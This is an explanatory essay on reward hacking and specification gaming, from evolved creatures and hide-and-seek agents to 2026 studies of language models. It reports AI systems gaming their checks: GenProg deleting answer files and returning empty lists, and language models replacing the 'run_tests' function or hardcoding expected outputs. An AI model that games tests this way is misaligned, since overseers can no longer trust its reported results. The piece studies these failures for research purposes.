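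The hide-and-seek experiments include a better test, although it concerns a behaviour the researchers wanted. In one variant, Baker and colleagues also rewarded hiders for eating food while they were out of sight. Each piece of food disappeared when a hider came close, and another appeared elsewhere in a central square. The hiders had to build a fort around the whole square to collect as much food as possible.

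| Side of the square, as a share of the arena | Training before hiders built the fort |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 15 billion samples |
| 1/5 | 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | never; they ignored the food and built a small fort |

The square in the second row has 44% more area than the one in the first, but the hiders needed three times as much training to learn to build the fort. The game and the training method were otherwise the same, so the difference probably comes from how much the hiders had to build before they received the larger reward. In the third row, a small fort already kept them hidden, and they stayed with it. Baker and colleagues don't report how many runs each result is based on.

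### Fidelity mostly decides which flaws exist

The repairs in the table support the idea that fidelity determines which bugs a search can use. When Sims, Cheney's group, Feldt and the NERO developers corrected their simulators, the exploits that depended on the errors disappeared. Better physics did not remove a reward loophole in any row. Sims's falling towers and Krčah's standing towers required a new test or a new score.

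Fidelity can also affect how soon a search finds an exploit. A longer time step in Sims's first simulator would have given the same twitch more speed, so even a small twitch would have raised a creature's rank. A search might then have found the exploit sooner, although nobody measured this.

A simulator error can also slow the search for the intended solution. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to guide a simulated robot arm to a point in the air. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution took five times as long after a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The networks compensated by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round by inertia.

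### Cases that fit badly

The three factors don't fully explain box surfing, because its value to the seekers depended on what the hiders did, and none of the factors covers an opponent's behavior.

The treasure room bug in Montezuma's Revenge is also a poor fit for a comparison by search volume, reward density and fidelity. Only one of the two versions of Go-Explore ended up with best routes that used the bug, probably because of how that version grouped screens and where it restarted.

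A third case that doesn't fit the comparison is GenProg, a program that uses evolution to repair faulty software. In one experiment, GenProg scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that, after several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. Feldt's exploit had to spread through copying, but this one raised every score immediately, so selection did not favour the program that had deleted the files over the others.

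### What the published record leaves out

A comparison of famous cases includes only searches that found an exploit. Researchers have little reason to publish a run in which an agent trained for a week without finding one. This omission also distorts the dates of the published discoveries.

Suppose an exploit has the same small chance of turning up in every episode, and every training run stops after the same number of episodes. The table shows what a reader would see if researchers reported only the successful runs.

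| Average wait if training never stopped | Share of runs that find the exploit | Average time of discovery in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 run lengths | 10% | 0.49 run lengths |
| 1 run length | 63% | 0.42 run lengths |
| 1/3 of a run length | 95% | 0.28 run lengths |

The exploit in the first row is 30 times harder to find than the one in the last row, but its reported discovery time is less than twice as long. A published figure such as 380 million episodes may therefore reflect how long the researchers trained as well as how hard the exploit was to find.

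Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their evolution strategy on Q\*bert three times at each of six settings. The "1 of 3" in the first table covers only one setting, and they don't say in the text whether any of the other 15 runs found the blinking pyramid.

The anthology also selected the older anecdotes for being striking. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers often treat such results as a distraction, fix the bug and move on. Many exploits were therefore probably never published. They think a badly chosen score is likely the most common source of surprises in digital evolution. But the first table contains twice as many bugs as reward loopholes, which suggests that its proportions are a poor guide to how often each kind occurs.

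The factors also changed together, so even accurate dates for every row could not separate the effects of search volume and fidelity. The early evolved creatures came from short searches with simple physics, while the hide-and-seek agents had a modern physics engine, hundreds of millions of episodes and opponents that learned. The table has no case that combines a 1990s simulator with hundreds of millions of trials, or a modern physics engine with only a few thousand.

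### A controlled study with planted flaws

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, avoided some of these problems by writing the flawed rewards themselves. They trained agents on nine such rewards, called proxies, and measured a true reward that the agents never received. The four environments were a traffic simulator, a model of a COVID epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

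The main comparison was between neural networks of different sizes, with parameter counts that varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
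| Traffic | average speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | too little weight on health | no | no |
| COVID | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | a penalty for shooting added | no | no |
| Glucose | health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of them, it dropped sharply at a certain network size as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions.

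The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The agent controlled some of the cars, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

An example with invented numbers shows how stopping on the ramp can improve the proxy, average speed, while worsening the true goal, average commute time. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 drive at 24 metres per second and take 42 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second, and the average speed across all 20 rises to 28.5. Those 19 now need only 33 seconds, but if the stopped car waits ten minutes, the average commute rises to 62 seconds.

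This example also suggests a reason for the abrupt change. A car that creeps onto the highway might slow everyone to 20 metres per second, which scores worse than merging properly or stopping. An agent would then be unable to move between merging properly and stopping through a series of small improvements. Pan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

In the epidemic model, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it restricted people before they could see signs of an outbreak, which the researchers considered politically damaging. In the glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, it must have prevented fewer than one visit for about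 every 4,200 extra units.

Pan and colleagues varied three other factors, each in one environment. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This is the closest the study comes to testing search volume. The same kind of proxy had looked harmless when they varied network size, so whether a flaw appears to matter can depend on which factor a study varies. In the traffic simulator, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In the epidemic model, more testing for infection gave the agent better information but tended to lower the true reward slightly.

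These results support a link between how capable an agent is and whether it exploits reward loopholes, but they provide little evidence about when an agent finds a loophole. The phase transitions occur between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they don't show a sudden change during a single run. The study also didn't vary how often rewards arrived or how accurate the simulators were.

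The researchers set out to study faulty rewards but also came across a simulator bug. When the proxy rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving without shooting, some agents triggered the bug, which held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. The researchers don't say how many agents used it or when they found it.

Checking a proxy early in training would not have given much warning. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards with less than 1% of training complete, and again when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower at the later point but usually still strongly positive. Among the cases they tested, only the average-speed proxy for merging had a negative correlation.

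They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. One measure was how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more unusual than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 50%. The best result was 88.9%, on one of the traffic tasks, but each of the three main detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

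### Measuring when an exploit takes over

Studies from 2026 directly measure when exploits emerge during training, although they train language models instead of game-playing agents. Results from Deng and colleagues show that this timing is hard to predict from a few runs. They defined onset as the point at which half of all attempts use the exploit. They ran each of eight training setups ten times, then used five of the runs to predict the median onset in the other five. The average error was 24%.

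That figure may understate the error, because it includes one setup with an error of exactly zero. This setup used a lower learning rate and so made smaller updates. Its error was probably zero because the exploit never took over before training ended, and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset in such runs. Without that setup, the average error is 27%. If hide-and-seek runs vary as much, three of them would probably give an even rougher estimate.

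The runs with a low learning rate made as many attempts per step as the standard ones, but the exploit apparently did not become dominant. Search volume affects how often a model finds an exploit, but how much the model changes after each success depends on the learning rate.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator of training, SimHack, which estimates how success on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model, and it predicted the median onset in the larger model with an average error of 11%. They used it to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real runs, these orderings delayed the exploit's takeover by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. The problems were the same, so exposure to different flaws can't explain the delay.

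How common a behaviour was at first also did not reliably predict its success. In one setting, the model could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the problem. Most answers that passed only those examples were initially ordinary faulty attempts, and far fewer simply stored the expected outputs, but the stored outputs eventually dominated. One such program returned the right numbers for three particular inputs and zero for everything else.

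*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied reward availability in a different sense. It followed models that switched from an exploit to honest solutions and later returned to the exploit. The experiment limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models tested, a lower limit shortened the honest phase and brought the exploit back sooner. Easier problems, which made honest reward more common, kept one model from returning to the exploit. The other model, which solved fewer problems, still returned to it.

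This is better evidence about reward than any comparison of the famous cases, because the limit changed while the exploit stayed the same. But the models had already found the exploit before the honest phase, so the result is about how strategies compete rather than how models discover exploits.

The date of an exploit also depends on how researchers define its start. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* requires both a gap between the flawed and clean rewards and visible use of the shortcut among high-scoring answers. It tries 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the step that most pairs give. Deng and colleagues date the start to when half of all attempts use the exploit, while the hide-and-seek timeline shows roughly when a strategy appeared. Comparing these dates directly would confuse an exploit's first use with its widespread use.

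### Searches that start with some knowledge

A search needs fewer trials when its first candidates are close to the flaw. The language models in Deng and colleagues' experiments could write programs before the training began. In the setting where a model could replace the test of its own answer, the prompt gave the name of the testing function, "run_tests", without showing its code. A language model can copy that name from the prompt, while a program that typed lowercase letters and underscores at random would need about 8 trillion tries, on average, to produce the nine characters.

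The 325 runs contained more than 19.3 million attempts, or about 59,000 per run, and the exploit took over in many runs. Each run averaged thousands of times fewer attempts than the number of episodes the seekers needed to learn box surfing. The tasks are too different for this ratio to measure the value of prior knowledge, but it shows that a small search budget does little to prevent exploits when the model already has the skills they require.

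A blind search can have a similar advantage if it starts from a program that a person wrote. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the program's output was in order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted. In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Random changes to existing code can easily produce this kind of exploit without any understanding of the tests, because disabling a working part of a program takes far fewer changes than writing a new one.
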